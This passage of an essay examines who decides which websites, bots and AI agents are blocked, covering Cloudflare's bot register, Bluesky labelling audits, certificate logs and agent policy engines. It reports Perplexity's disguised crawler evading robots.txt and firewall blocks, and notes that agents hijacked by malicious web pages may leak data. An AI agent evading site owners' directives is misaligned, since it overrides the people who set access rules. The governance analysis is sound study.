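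In October 2024 Italy's parliament widened the scheme. An address could now be blocked if it was used predominantly, rather than exclusively, for piracy, and VPNs and public DNS services also had to block addresses. Later that month a mistaken request blocked a domain that Google Drive uses for downloads, and many Italians couldn't access their files for hours. In 2025 AGCOM extended the system beyond live sport to events such as film premieres.

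Sommese, Sperotto and colleagues (2025), in *90th Minute*, used an unofficial copy of the list to find hundreds of legitimate websites at the blocked addresses. Pirates could move to new addresses, while the old ones stayed blocked for whoever rented them next.

These findings show that the system harms innocent site owners, but they don't show that the football industry captured AGCOM or parliament. A legislator who only wanted to reduce piracy could have voted for every extension, and a 30-minute deadline would produce mistakes at shared addresses even if nobody involved had a stake in the outcome. If AGCOM acted within minutes for broadcasters but took weeks over equally clear evidence of a wrongful block, that would be stronger evidence of capture.

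The scheme shows how a state can take over other people's enforcement points. Cloudflare refused to apply the list to its free public DNS service, and in January 2026 AGCOM announced a fine of about €14 million. States can also press for looser rules, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

### Rating a competitor's agents

The third route to capture is rivalry. Enigma alleged that this was why Malwarebytes flagged its software. Google could face a similar accusation over agents because it runs reCAPTCHA, which many websites use to tell people from bots, and also makes a browser and AI models that power agents.

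Google's *reCAPTCHA and Web Bots Agents* (2025), a set of slides for a standards meeting in Madrid, describes how reputation scores for agents might work. A company that runs agents would have its own reputation, which badly behaved users would lower. Google wanted to track each user separately, under a pseudonym, so that a few abusers wouldn't harm the other users. It also wanted a way to tell an agent's operator when a particular visit had gone wrong. It listed Chrome among the agents it expected soon, alongside browsers from Perplexity and OpenAI.

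Google would then be scoring its competitors' agents as well as its own. The slides contain no scores or decisions, so they show a conflict of interest but not that Google has acted on it. The proposal to separate users is fairer to rivals than giving a whole company one score, at least if Google applies it to everyone.

### How an agent gets on Cloudflare's register

Cloudflare's register of approved bots and agents matters more today, because its network sits in front of roughly a fifth of all websites. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself reliably, for example with Web Bot Auth, which attaches a cryptographic signature to each request. The agent must also obey robots.txt, make requests at a reasonable rate and not evade site owners' wishes.

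An agent's maker applies to Cloudflare through an online form. Employees used to check every application against an internal rubric, and applicants complained that the process felt like a black box. Laxman's *BotBase for Operators* announced a new process in August 2026. Annual applications had by then grown about sevenfold since 2023. Software now looks for duplicates and tests whether the agent's proof of identity works. A person reviews doubtful cases, and rejected applicants learn why they were rejected so they can fix the problem and reapply.

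Cloudflare can also remove an agent. Some grounds for removal don't involve misconduct, such as an attacker taking over the agent's addresses, and others require judgment, such as whether the agent's traffic fits its declared purpose. The August changes help applicants, but neither the policy nor Laxman's announcement provides an independent appeal for removed agents.

In October, Cloudflare's *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026) introduced ongoing checks on whether approved bots obey robots.txt and respond properly to HTTP 429, the code a server sends to slow a visitor down. These checks leave less room for favouritism than a private rubric does, provided Cloudflare acts on the results the same way for everyone.

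Some of the companies on the register compete with Cloudflare. In August 2025, Cloudflare created a class for "signed agents", which many different users can direct, and it has since merged that class into the Verified list. Lee's *The age of agents* named the first four outside members: ChatGPT agent, Block's Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Browserbase and Anchor Browser rent out remote browsers for agents, much as Cloudflare does with Browser Rendering, which joined the class the same day. Cloudflare also gives Browser Rendering a bot score of 1, its rating for traffic that is certainly automated. The early approval of two competitors suggests that Cloudflare wasn't trying to hurt its rivals, but four approvals can't show how it treats everyone else.

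### The removal of Perplexity

On 4 August 2025 Cloudflare took Perplexity off the list of verified bots. Customers had complained that Perplexity was still getting their content after they had disallowed its crawlers in robots.txt and blocked them with firewall rules. Corral, Singhal and colleagues, in *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, describe how Cloudflare investigated:

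1. It bought new domains that no search engine had indexed and put websites on them.
2. It barred all bots in each site's robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared crawlers.
3. It asked Perplexity questions about the sites, and Perplexity answered with details of what was on them.
4. It examined the traffic and found visits that looked like Chrome on a Mac, from addresses outside Perplexity's published range.

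Cloudflare estimated that Perplexity's declared crawler made 20 to 25 million requests a day across its network, and that the disguised crawler made 3 to 6 million. When Cloudflare ran the same test on ChatGPT, OpenAI's crawler read robots.txt and stopped. Cloudflare removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots and added the disguised crawler to a blocking rule available to all its customers, including those on the free plan.

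Perplexity replied in *Agents or Bots? Making Sense of AI on the Open Web* that Cloudflare had blamed it for another company's traffic. It said most of the millions of requests came from Browserbase, a service Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It suggested that Cloudflare had either made a basic mistake or wanted publicity. It also rejected the comparison with a crawler. According to Stan Ventures' summary, Perplexity argues that its agents fetch a page because a user has asked about it, so they are the user's tools and not autonomous bots.

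Outsiders can't easily settle the disagreement about volume because Cloudflare identified the disguised crawler with machine learning and network signals that it didn't publish in full. Three weeks later, Cloudflare approved Browserbase as a signed agent. If Perplexity was right, Cloudflare had approved the source of the traffic it had just condemned, although by then Browserbase was signing its requests.

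But the removal doesn't depend on the volume. The test sites were new and unlisted and barred Perplexity's crawlers by name, yet Perplexity described their contents, which is good evidence that it broke the register's rules. Perplexity's argument about users is a reason to change the rules for agents that fetch one page on request, though people can reasonably disagree about that.

Cloudflare had something to gain, since the post that announced Perplexity's removal from the list also explained how Cloudflare's products would stop the traffic. OpenAI's ChatGPT passed the test that Perplexity failed, which counts against capture. This evidence would be stronger if Cloudflare had published results for every AI assistant on the list. Google, for instance, tells site owners that its fetchers generally ignore robots.txt when a user has requested the page. If Cloudflare approved a fetcher like that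 while excluding Perplexity for the same conduct, it would have to explain the difference.

### The "Accountable" label

Google, Apple and Microsoft each use one crawler both to build a search index and to collect training data. A site that blocks the crawler to keep its articles out of AI models therefore risks disappearing from search results. In July 2026 Cloudflare announced that from 15 September, customers who blocked AI training would block these three crawlers too.

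It then changed its mind. In August, Lee, in *Say it once*, set out four conditions that would let a mixed crawler through. Its owner must respect a "no training" preference in robots.txt, let sites opt out of AI summaries, show them which pages it made available for training along with data on search results, and demonstrate publicly that opting out of training doesn't hurt a site's search ranking. On 15 September, Cloudflare's *Have it both ways* (2026) announced an "Accountable" designation as part of a model shared with the three companies. As Rijo explains in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* (2026), site owners now have four settings:

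| Setting for AI training | Crawlers of Google, Apple and Microsoft | Training-only crawlers, such as those of Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Allowed | Allowed |
| Disallow AI Training | Allowed for search | Blocked |
| Block on pages with ads | Blocked on those pages | Blocked on those pages |
| Block | Blocked, including for search | Blocked |

Under the second setting, Cloudflare itself blocks OpenAI's training crawler, but Google's crawler still collects the page, and the site owner has to trust Google not to train on it. Southern (2026), in *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*, notes that Google and Apple already honour training opt-outs, but Bing does not yet support the robots.txt rule, and Microsoft is aiming for early 2027. If the September label carries the August conditions, Microsoft received the label before it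 met the first condition.

The label also rewards companies for using one bot for several activities, which Cloudflare used to criticise. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity, it said that well-meaning companies use a separate bot for each activity, so that site owners don't have to allow all of them or none. Amazon, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI run training-only crawlers, as Cloudflare recommended, and those are the ones it blocks.

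This is the best evidence of uneven rules in the register's history, but it can be explained without assuming that Cloudflare wanted to please Google. About 17% of Cloudflare's sites block AI training, while under 1% block search. Most owners evidently want search traffic, and the July plan would have reduced it for many of them. Cloudflare could also have given Microsoft extra time because cutting off Bing would have hurt the same owners. A small search company could test this by making the same promise as Microsoft and applying for the label. If Cloudflare refused, that would strongly suggest Microsoft got its exception because of its size.

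### Whether the site owner really decides

Critics object to the register's structure more than to any one decision. Agent Community says an agent has to apply, satisfy Cloudflare's policy and reach a minimum volume of traffic, which puts new and specialised agents at a disadvantage. (The July 2026 policy doesn't mention a minimum.) It accepts that careful vetting makes the register more useful to paying customers, but argues that vetting also gives Cloudflare a business advantage other companies can't easily match. In *Cloudflare Wades into the Battle Over AI Consent and Compensation*, Radsch welcomed the control Cloudflare gave publishers in 2025 but worried about how much power it was gathering.

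Cloudflare also sells access to the sites it protects. According to The Next Web (2026), its "Pay Per Crawl" product, which charged AI companies for fetching pages, is becoming "Pay Per Use", which pays publishers when their work shapes an AI answer. Cloudflare also offers site search for agents and has built a browser for them. *Building an open Agentic Internet* (Galilee, Papper and Galloni) describes Cloudflare as a neutral layer that site owners and agent builders can trust to be "on their side, not competing with them". It adds that Cloudflare gives its own products no privileged route and builds on open standards. That may be true of the technology, but Cloudflare competes with some of the companies it rates.

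Cloudflare has also become a partner of one of these companies, OpenAI. In July 2026 the two began a pilot to see whether Cloudflare's network data could help ChatGPT find fresh pages (The Next Web, *Cloudflare spent a year blocking AI crawlers*). In October Cloudflare (2026) announced further work with OpenAI. Cloudflare had praised OpenAI's crawlers a year before the pilot, so the partnership can't explain the praise unless the two were already planning it. But if the new checks caught OpenAI breaking the rules, Cloudflare would now have a reason to be lenient.

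Cloudflare's main answer is that the final decision "is ultimately up to the individual site owner," as Laxman writes. Operators of mail blocklists have used the same defence for decades, and it is partly right here too. Owners can allow an agent that isn't on the register or block one that is. In August, Cloudflare dropped its plan to block agents by default on new customers' advertising pages. Anyone can also publish a rival list of trusted agents in an open format that Cloudflare helped design, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*.

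But site owners have less control in practice. Cloudflare's default bot settings have historically exempted verified bots, so an agent that loses verified status can be blocked by sites whose owners never considered it. In *Cloudflare Will Write Your Robots.txt, And It Has A Point*, Manic (2026) criticises the tool that writes a site's robots.txt from three settings for being unable to express a policy for a single crawler. Owners who want such a policy can turn the tool off and write the file themselves. A large publisher has staff to do this, but the owner of a small blog will probably keep what Cloudflare set up.

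### When the maker chooses for its own agents

Anthropic's domain check raises the same questions, because Anthropic competes with companies whose websites its users' agents may need to read. It could gain by blocking Claude Code from those sites. There is no public evidence that it has done so, since the refusal of deepseek.com was only a failed check.

Shilkov queried the service by hand, so a researcher could probably compare rivals' sites with similar ones in an afternoon. Testing auto mode would take longer. To distinguish bias from the classifier's ordinary mistakes, the researcher would have to repeat the same request and command many times, changing only the company involved.

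A maker also has interests besides competing with rivals. If the domain check also covers copyright traps, as Shilkov guessed, some refusals protect Anthropic from lawsuits rather than users from harm. A company may reasonably want that protection, but it should tell users, who would otherwise assume that the page was dangerous.

Self-interest can also lead a maker to allow too much. Every interruption makes an agent less convenient, so a company that sells agents has some reason to let doubtful actions through. A test for wrongful blocks alone would miss this. If the maker also took a commission from online shops, it would be in much the same position as eyeo. A researcher could then check whether its agents bought more readily from risky shops that paid the commission than from equally risky shops that didn't.

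## Competition, public records and outside audit as checks

A researcher who wants to test an operator for bias needs to see its decisions, but most operators publish few of them. Competitors, public records and outside auditors can all make an operator easier to check. But they also divide control or slow decisions, and there are good reasons to want a single party to decide.

### Why decide only once

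Suppose an agent opens a confidential contract and emails a summary to someone outside the company. The document store allows the first step because the user may read the contract. The mail system allows the second because the user may write to outsiders, so the contract leaks even though both systems applied their rules.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) uses a case like this to argue that a company should make one decision about an agent's whole plan. In Tallam's design, a single policy engine bases that decision on what the agent intends to do, what it has already done in the session, and who delegated the task to it. The company's network, login, device and data controls then carry out the decision instead of each making its own.

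Delegation matters because an agent may have permissions that the person it works for lacks. Suppose an employee may read and edit a file. She asks a planning agent that may read and email it, and that agent passes the work to another that may read, email and delete it. If $K_1$, $K_2$ and $K_3$ are their permissions, the last agent gets only what all three have in common:

$$K_1\cap K_2\cap K_3=\{\text{read}\}$$

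Tallam built the core of this engine and ran it on 5,000 random chains of delegation. It computed the right permissions every time, and in a separate speed test the average decision took about 5 to 15 microseconds. The tests show that the rule can be computed quickly, but not that a company could easily deploy it, because the agents and the company's controls were simulated.

To stop agents from getting around a central policy, Tran, Dhesi and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Agent Security as a Networking Problem*, borrow from SANE and Ethane, two designs for company networks from 2006 and 2007. Both put the rules in a central controller and left simple switches to enforce them. Ethane's main argument was that a network policy works only if all traffic passes through the enforcement point. The same is true of agents, because an agent that a malicious web page has taken over can't be trusted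 to stop its own leaks. Tran and colleagues would therefore place a small program, called a sidecar, beside each agent and send all the agent's requests and messages through it. The sidecar can allow a request, remove sensitive details from it, refuse it or ask the user. Its rules come from a control plane that the agents can't reach.

They admit that an attacker might still mislead the sidecar by manipulating the context the agent supplies, and that the sidecar cannot control data once it leaves the company.

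These are good arguments for having one rule-maker inside an organisation, but they don't show that every organisation needs the same one. In the design by Tran and colleagues, the control plane belongs to the company whose agents it governs. A hospital could forbid its agents to send patient records anywhere, a newspaper could let its agents write to strangers freely, and each could enforce its own rules completely.

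A company can decide for itself what its agents may do and still benefit from what a shared operator learns about attacks on other adopters. Its engine could consult several outside lists, much as a mail filter adds up weighted listings, and then decide once about the whole plan. The outside operators would judge particular sites, and the company could replace any of these operators.

A single decider is also an obvious target for attackers. Tallam calls the compromise of the engine potentially "catastrophic" and wants the integrity of its records to depend on something outside it, so that an attacker who controls the decisions can't also rewrite the evidence. Outside evidence would also help with the less dramatic problem of an operator that makes honest mistakes.

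### Choosing another list

In a 2016 post about why there are so many mail blocklists, the email consultancy Word to the Wise argued that different kinds of abuse need different policies. People review each removal from the Spamhaus Blocklist. The Composite Blocking List is mostly automated and covers machines that send mail but aren't real mail servers. A third list contains addresses that, according to their owners, shouldn't be sending mail at all.

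Competition works as a check when an operator that blocks too much wanted mail loses adopters. Daniel Knight preferred the RBL to ORBS for roughly this reason. But adopters have less choice than they might expect from the number of lists, because Spamhaus runs two of the three lists just described and has long distributed the CBL's data as part of another.

When there are many lists, senders also have to find out which one is blocking them. Word to the Wise reported in 2013 that a company was copying real blocklists, selling the copies under another name and charging senders for removal from the copies, which left them on the originals.

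Mastodon shows more clearly how adopters choose, because its moderators write their own rules. Mastodon is social-network software that anyone can run on their own server. The servers exchange posts, and a server's moderators can block another server entirely. In *Understanding Community-Level Blocklists in Decentralized Social Media*, Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2025) compared five blocklists that moderators share and interviewed 12 people, nearly all of them moderators.

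The blocklists use quite different criteria. FediNuke is for severe and notorious cases. After a manual review, CARIAD adds servers that 51% of its sources block. Seirdy Tier-0 requires a server to appear on at least 15 of 27 other blocklists. The tool FediBlockHole lets moderators subscribe to such lists and still overrule individual entries, which Claude Code's domain check doesn't allow.

The 15-of-27 rule protects well against one moderator's grudge. If each source had a 10% chance of wrongly blocking a given server, and the sources erred independently, the chance of 15 or more making the same mistake would be about five in a billion. But moderators copy from one another, so 15 entries might all come from one person's judgment. Outsiders can't check whether this has happened, because the maintainer of Seirdy Tier-0 keeps the names of the 27 sources private.

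Size also protects a server from being blocked. Two of the moderators wanted to block mastodon.social, one of the largest servers, because they thought its moderation was poor, but this would have cut their own users off from a huge number of people. This is a *network effect*, in which a service becomes harder to leave as more people use it.

A programmer who switches domain lists doesn't lose contact with friends, so this effect should be weaker for agents. But the operator with the most adopters sees the most attacks, which may make its list better than a newcomer's even if the newcomer treats site owners more fairly.

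### Bluesky's default

Bluesky, a social network with 41.41 million users at the end of 2025, was designed to let people choose their moderators. Services called labellers attach labels such as "spam" or "rude" to posts and accounts, and an app hides content based on those labels. Anyone can run a labeller. Balduf et al. (2024) counted 62 accounts that had announced themselves as labellers by 1 May 2024, less than two months after Bluesky opened the system to outsiders.

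In practice, nearly everyone uses Bluesky's own labeller. *Bluesky, censorship and country-based moderation* (Hof, 2025) reports that the official app applies it to every user, with no way to opt out. Makers of other apps can drop it, but the app stores require social apps to have moderation, and Bluesky's labeller is free to reuse. The *Bluesky Report* describes one exception, Deer, a modified version of the official app that lets users remove the main labeller.

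In April 2025, after Turkish courts ordered blocks on accounts, Bluesky hid 18 accounts and two posts from people who opened its app in Turkey. It used a separate labeller for that country, which most other apps didn't apply, so people in Turkey could see the hidden accounts by opening a different app. Hof thinks the censorship still worked, because few people use other apps or know that they can. He doesn't count how many switched, but he is probably right. He concludes that how widely a network's users are spread across different services matters more than what its technology permits.

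The same would probably happen if Claude Code offered a menu of domain lists. An employer who disagreed with Anthropic could pick another list, which would be better than turning the check off. But most programmers would never open the menu. The owner of a blocked site would benefit only if many programmers used it, or if the default combined several lists.

### How a log exposes a hidden change

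Websites once had a problem with certificates much like the one a blocked site has with agent checks. A browser uses a certificate to confirm that a bank's website belongs to the bank. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and a browser generally accepts one for any domain from any authority it trusts. A careless authority could therefore give a stranger a certificate in the bank's name, and the bank might never know.

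Google's engineers developed Certificate Transparency, a system that makes website certificates public. A certificate authority submits each certificate to several logs and gets back signed, dated receipts. Chrome has required these receipts for all new certificates since 2018, so an authority that skips the logs can't sell certificates that Chrome will accept. Domain owners can sign up with a monitoring service that emails them whenever a certificate for their domain appears.

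A log like this is *append-only*, meaning that its operator can add entries but can't change or remove old ones without leaving evidence. It works as follows:

1. The log computes a hash of each entry, a short code that changes if anything in the entry changes.
2. It combines the hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on until one hash remains. This last hash is the root.
3. The log's operator signs the root and publishes it, and outsiders save copies.
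4. When the log has grown, the operator has to supply a short proof that the new root still covers all the old entries in the same order.

With four entries whose hashes are $h_1$ to $h_4$, the root is

$$R=H\big(H(h_1,h_2),\,H(h_3,h_4)\big)$$

where $H$ is the hash function. Changing the second entry changes $h_2$, then $H(h_1,h_2)$, then $R$. Anyone who saved the old root can then catch the operator, who has no valid proof connecting it to the new one. Checking a single entry is also cheap. In a log of a million entries it takes about 20 hashes, since each step up the tree halves what is left.

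One of Tallam's experiments shows why the saved copies are essential. It used a simpler log in which each record contained the hash of the record before it. Tallam deleted one random record in each of 2,000 trials, and checking the hashes exposed 88.2% of the deletions. The rest went undetected because they removed the last record, whose hash no later record contained. When Tallam also regularly certified the newest hash, detection rose to 100%.

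The 88.2% detection rate depends on the length of the log. A random deletion hits the last of $n$ records, where it goes undetected, with probability $1/n$, so a miss rate of 11.8% suggests that the test logs contained only about eight or nine records. In a long log, almost every random deletion would be caught. But someone who wants to hide a decision made a minute ago will delete the latest records. Outsiders therefore need to save the newest hash often. They also need to compare their copies, in case the operator is showing different histories to different people.

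### Symantec and Entrust

In September 2015 Google found in the logs a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it during testing. Symantec investigated and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google's engineers went back to the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec looked again and found another 164, covering 76 domains, and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered.

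In January 2017 an outside researcher, Andrew Ayer, found more improperly issued Symantec certificates in the logs. That March a Google engineer proposed on a public mailing list that Chrome gradually stop trusting the company. Google said the problems affected at least 30,000 certificates, while Symantec said 127 and called Google's account exaggerated. After months of public argument, Google settled on a plan that gave websites more than a year to replace their certificates. Symantec sold the business to a competitor, DigiCert.

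The Entrust decision depended more on public incident reports. When an authority breaks the rules, browser makers expect it to explain publicly what happened and how it will prevent a repeat. In May 2024 Mozilla, which makes Firefox, published a list of Entrust's recent incidents and asked the company to respond. On 27 June, Google announced in *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates. It cited six years of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve.

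Chrome's block began on 12 November, and Apple and Mozilla set their own cut-off dates later that month, according to DigiCert. All three used the date on the log's receipt to tell old certificates from new ones, so websites could keep their existing Entrust certificates until they expired. An authority can't backdate this receipt, as it could its own certificates, because another company issues it.

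Google had at least as much power over Entrust as Spamhaus has over a sender, and it had a conflict of interest because it runs its own certificate authority. Still, Entrust knew the rules, could respond to the evidence and had more than four months' notice. Outsiders could compare Google's reasons with the incident reports, and two other browser makers reached the same conclusion. But the public record could not give Entrust or its customers a say in the outcome.

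### Which decisions an operator could publish

Anthropic could put its domain list in a log of this kind, with a broad reason for each block and any later reversal. This would reveal little, since anyone can already query the service by hand, as Shilkov did. WebFetch could also ignore any block that arrived without a receipt from a log, just as Chrome rejects unlogged certificates. Receipts take seconds to issue, so this would hardly delay an urgent block.

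A permanent record can hurt innocent people. If an operator wrongly calls a small shop malicious, the accusation stays in the log even after the operator withdraws it. Whoever displays the log should show the withdrawal next to the original entry.

The method works much less well for auto mode, because an outsider could not judge from a hash of a private conversation whether the decision was right. The hash could still help the user prove later what the classifier had received and what decision it had returned.

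Even a simpler record can be useful. Bluesky's labellers publish their decisions, including those for particular countries, as a stream that anyone can download. When Bluesky hid accounts in Turkey, people elsewhere could therefore look up which ones. By the end of 2025 the Turkish labeller had hidden 25 accounts and six posts. When Bluesky withdraws a label, it adds an entry cancelling the old one, so its corrections are public too.

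### An audit nobody commissioned

Researchers have used Bluesky's public stream to audit its main labeller without needing the company's permission. Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service*, collected all 18.3 million labels that the labeller issued in 2025. (The same labels also served as data for *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026), a study of whether freely available models could do this work.)

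Singh and colleagues sampled 1,000 labelled posts to measure wrongful labels, about 111 for each of nine kinds of harm. Two of the researchers judged each post, and a third broke ties. They agreed with Bluesky that a post was harmful in 83.7% of cases, including every post labelled "porn" but only 50.9% of those labelled "rude". Bluesky's moderators may have been right in some of the disputed cases, since most of the "rude" posts were replies and the researchers judged them without seeing the conversation.

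The 83.7% also gives rare labels as much weight as common ones. Bluesky applied "porn" to 7.4 million of the posts in the study and "rude" to only 220,000. Weighting the nine results by how often Bluesky used each label raises overall agreement to about 95%. An operator would naturally prefer that figure, and it describes the typical label better, but the 50.9% agreement on "rude" matters more to someone whose post received that label.

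To measure missed harms, the researchers drew 1,000 random posts and judged 27 of them harmful. Bluesky had labelled six of the 27, or 22%. With so few harmful posts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 41%, but even at 41% Bluesky would miss most of what these researchers considered harmful.

They could also investigate why, because Bluesky had published the code that turns an image classifier's scores into labels. For example, a score of at least 0.96 for self-harm triggers the "self-harm" label. The researchers ran the published rules on 336 images that Bluesky had labelled, and the rules flagged 311 of them, so the code was probably close to what Bluesky used. They found 336 similar images without labels and judged 36 of these harmful. In 22 of the 36, a relevant score was below its threshold. The classifier had scored the other 14 highly in a category that the rules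 ignored.

This gives Bluesky something specific to fix, although lower thresholds would also label more harmless pictures. Bluesky (2026) had already noted in its transparency report that users upload half a million posts with images or video every day, so a 1% error rate could affect up to 5,000 of them.

An outside audit still misses a lot. Singh and colleagues could retrieve only 10.7 million of the 15.7 million labelled posts, because the rest had disappeared or were on servers they couldn't reach. If Bluesky's worst mistakes led people to delete their posts or leave, the sample would underrepresent those mistakes. The researchers also found 206,724 reversed labels on posts. The public stream doesn't record why Bluesky reversed them, though an auditor inside the company could read the complaints.

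### Who hires the auditor

An auditor who works inside a company depends on it for cooperation and usually for payment. Browser makers require certificate authorities to have annual audits, which the authorities pay for. Symantec and Entrust both had such audits, but people reading public logs and incident reports found many of the problems that led browsers to drop them.

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires very large platforms to pay for a yearly independent audit. Article 37 includes rules meant to limit the pressure this payment puts on auditors. A firm can't audit a platform if, in the previous year, it sold the platform other services related to the audited matters. It also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. But the platform still chooses the firm, and may prefer one with a reputation for leniency.

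A paid outside auditor can still find real faults, as Apollo Research did in auto mode's classifier. But Apollo was looking for harms that the classifier missed. The owners of wrongly blocked websites would want an audit that looks for harmless things being blocked, but they don't hire the auditors.

Adopters could pay into a fund, and a board that includes site owners could choose the auditor. The auditor could then publish its findings without the operator's approval. Operators could fairly object if the auditor released spam traps or private conversations, so in those cases it would have to publish totals and made-up examples instead.

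Governments began to require audits of AI developers in 2026. An Illinois law signed in July requires large developers of frontier models to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, agreed under a voluntary accord with the White House to hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported.

These measures probably won't do much for a blocked website. They apply to companies that develop powerful AI, whether or not those companies decide which sites an agent may visit. Spamhaus and Cloudflare aren't among the six companies, although both can shut out many more people than a typical AI developer. Anthropic is one of the six, and an auditor might test auto mode as one of its safeguards, but counting the harmless sites that the domain check refuses would be a separate task. The accord's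 minimum standards for internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so its auditors might still be asked to look at such services.

### What exists for agents

Engineers have proposed several ways to make agents and their policy services more accountable, and have built some of them.

| Proposal | What it lets someone check | Progress |
|---|---|---|
| Signed requests, such as Web Bot Auth | A website can verify which agent is visiting | In use, including at Cloudflare |
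| Omega's log of actions | A user can check what an agent did and which policy applied | Working research system |
| Tallam's evidence records | An investigator can reconstruct decisions and detect missing records | Core built and tested in simulation |
| Sidecars with a company control plane | A company can apply its rules to everything its agents send out | Published design |
| A standard way to inspect an agent's plan | A policy engine can judge the whole plan before the agent acts | Few agent systems support it |
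| An appeal channel for blocked sites | An owner can dispute a block | Common for mail lists; the domain check's reply in 2025 had no contact |

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, the most complete of the research systems. Omega runs on commercially available AMD and Nvidia hardware that hides an agent's data even from the cloud company running the machine. Software outside the agent's control checks each action against a written policy before allowing it. It then records the action and the decision in a log that reveals tampering, and the user receives the log along with the agent's result.

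Omega provides nothing to a website that the agent refused to visit. Most other proposals have the same gap, because their designers were mainly trying to protect the company that runs the agents. Signed requests help site owners, but only once an agent has decided to visit.

Standards could make some of these ideas easier to adopt. Tallam thinks the most valuable standard would let any policy engine inspect an agent's plan, and mentions a Cloud Security Alliance working group, to which Tallam belongs, as a possible place to develop it. Such a standard would help companies avoid leaks like the one involving the contract. A common format for publishing and disputing blocks would do more for site owners and need much less new technology, since mail operators and certificate authorities have already developed most of the parts.

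### One wrongful block, with and without checks

Suppose a woman sells sewing patterns from a small website. Agents visit it 20 times a day, and one visit in 50 leads to a sale that earns her $30, so agents bring her about $12 a day. On 1 March the operator of a domain list wrongly marks her site as malicious because its checkout script resembles one that thieves use.

In the first case, every agent maker uses this list, and the operator has no rivals, public record or outside auditor. Agents stop visiting that day and buy patterns elsewhere. The shop owner's server logs don't record the refusals. By April she suspects that sales are down, but a loss of $12 a day is easy to mistake for a slow month, and she spends two weekends trying to improve her search ranking. In mid-May a regular customer mentions that his agent wouldn't open her site. She writes to the agent's maker, which refers her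 to the operator. The operator removes the entry on 30 May without explanation. By then she has lost 90 days of sales to agents, worth $1,080. The operator keeps the rule that caused the entry, so other shops with the same script stay blocked.

In this version of the example, the operator has a competitor with half the market, a public log and an outside auditor. The block takes effect only once it is in the log, where the entry names the checkout script, and a monitoring service emails the shop owner within the hour. She replies that the script is harmless and that the competitor hasn't flagged it, and an employee of the operator removes the block on 3 March. She has lost two days of sales to half her agent visitors, or $12.

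Most of that improvement comes from the public log. If every adopter had still used the same list, she would have lost $24, so the competitor saved her only $12. A competitor would matter more if the operator refused to admit its mistake.

In April the auditor checks 1,000 random entries from a list of 100,000. Suppose 400 of these are harmless shops with the same script, whose owners never signed up for emails. Any particular shop has only a 1% chance of being in the sample, but the chance that the sample includes at least one of them is

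$$1-0.99^{400}\approx 0.98$$

or about 98%. The auditor finds a few, the operator corrects its rule, and all 400 shops come off the list. If only four shops had used the script, the auditor would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of them, and an owner in that position would still need the log.

| | No checks | All three checks |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's owner | Learns of the block in mid-May and loses $1,080 | Learns within an hour and loses $12 |
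| Her customers | Their agents shop elsewhere, usually without their noticing | Half can still reach her, and the rest can look up the reason |
| The operator | Learns of one bad entry in May | Learns of one in March and of the bad rule in April |
| Other shops with the script | Stay blocked | Come off the list in April |
| A real thief | Has to query the service to learn of a block | Can get the same email as an honest owner |

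The checks cost money as well. If the auditor spends 15 minutes on each entry and charges $100 an hour, auditing the sample costs $25,000. If the 400 shops were each losing $12 a day, or $4,800 a day in total, the audit would be worth its price if it ended the block six days sooner. But the operator would pay for the audit and the shops would get the benefit, so the operator has little reason to buy one unless adopters insist on it or the law requires it.
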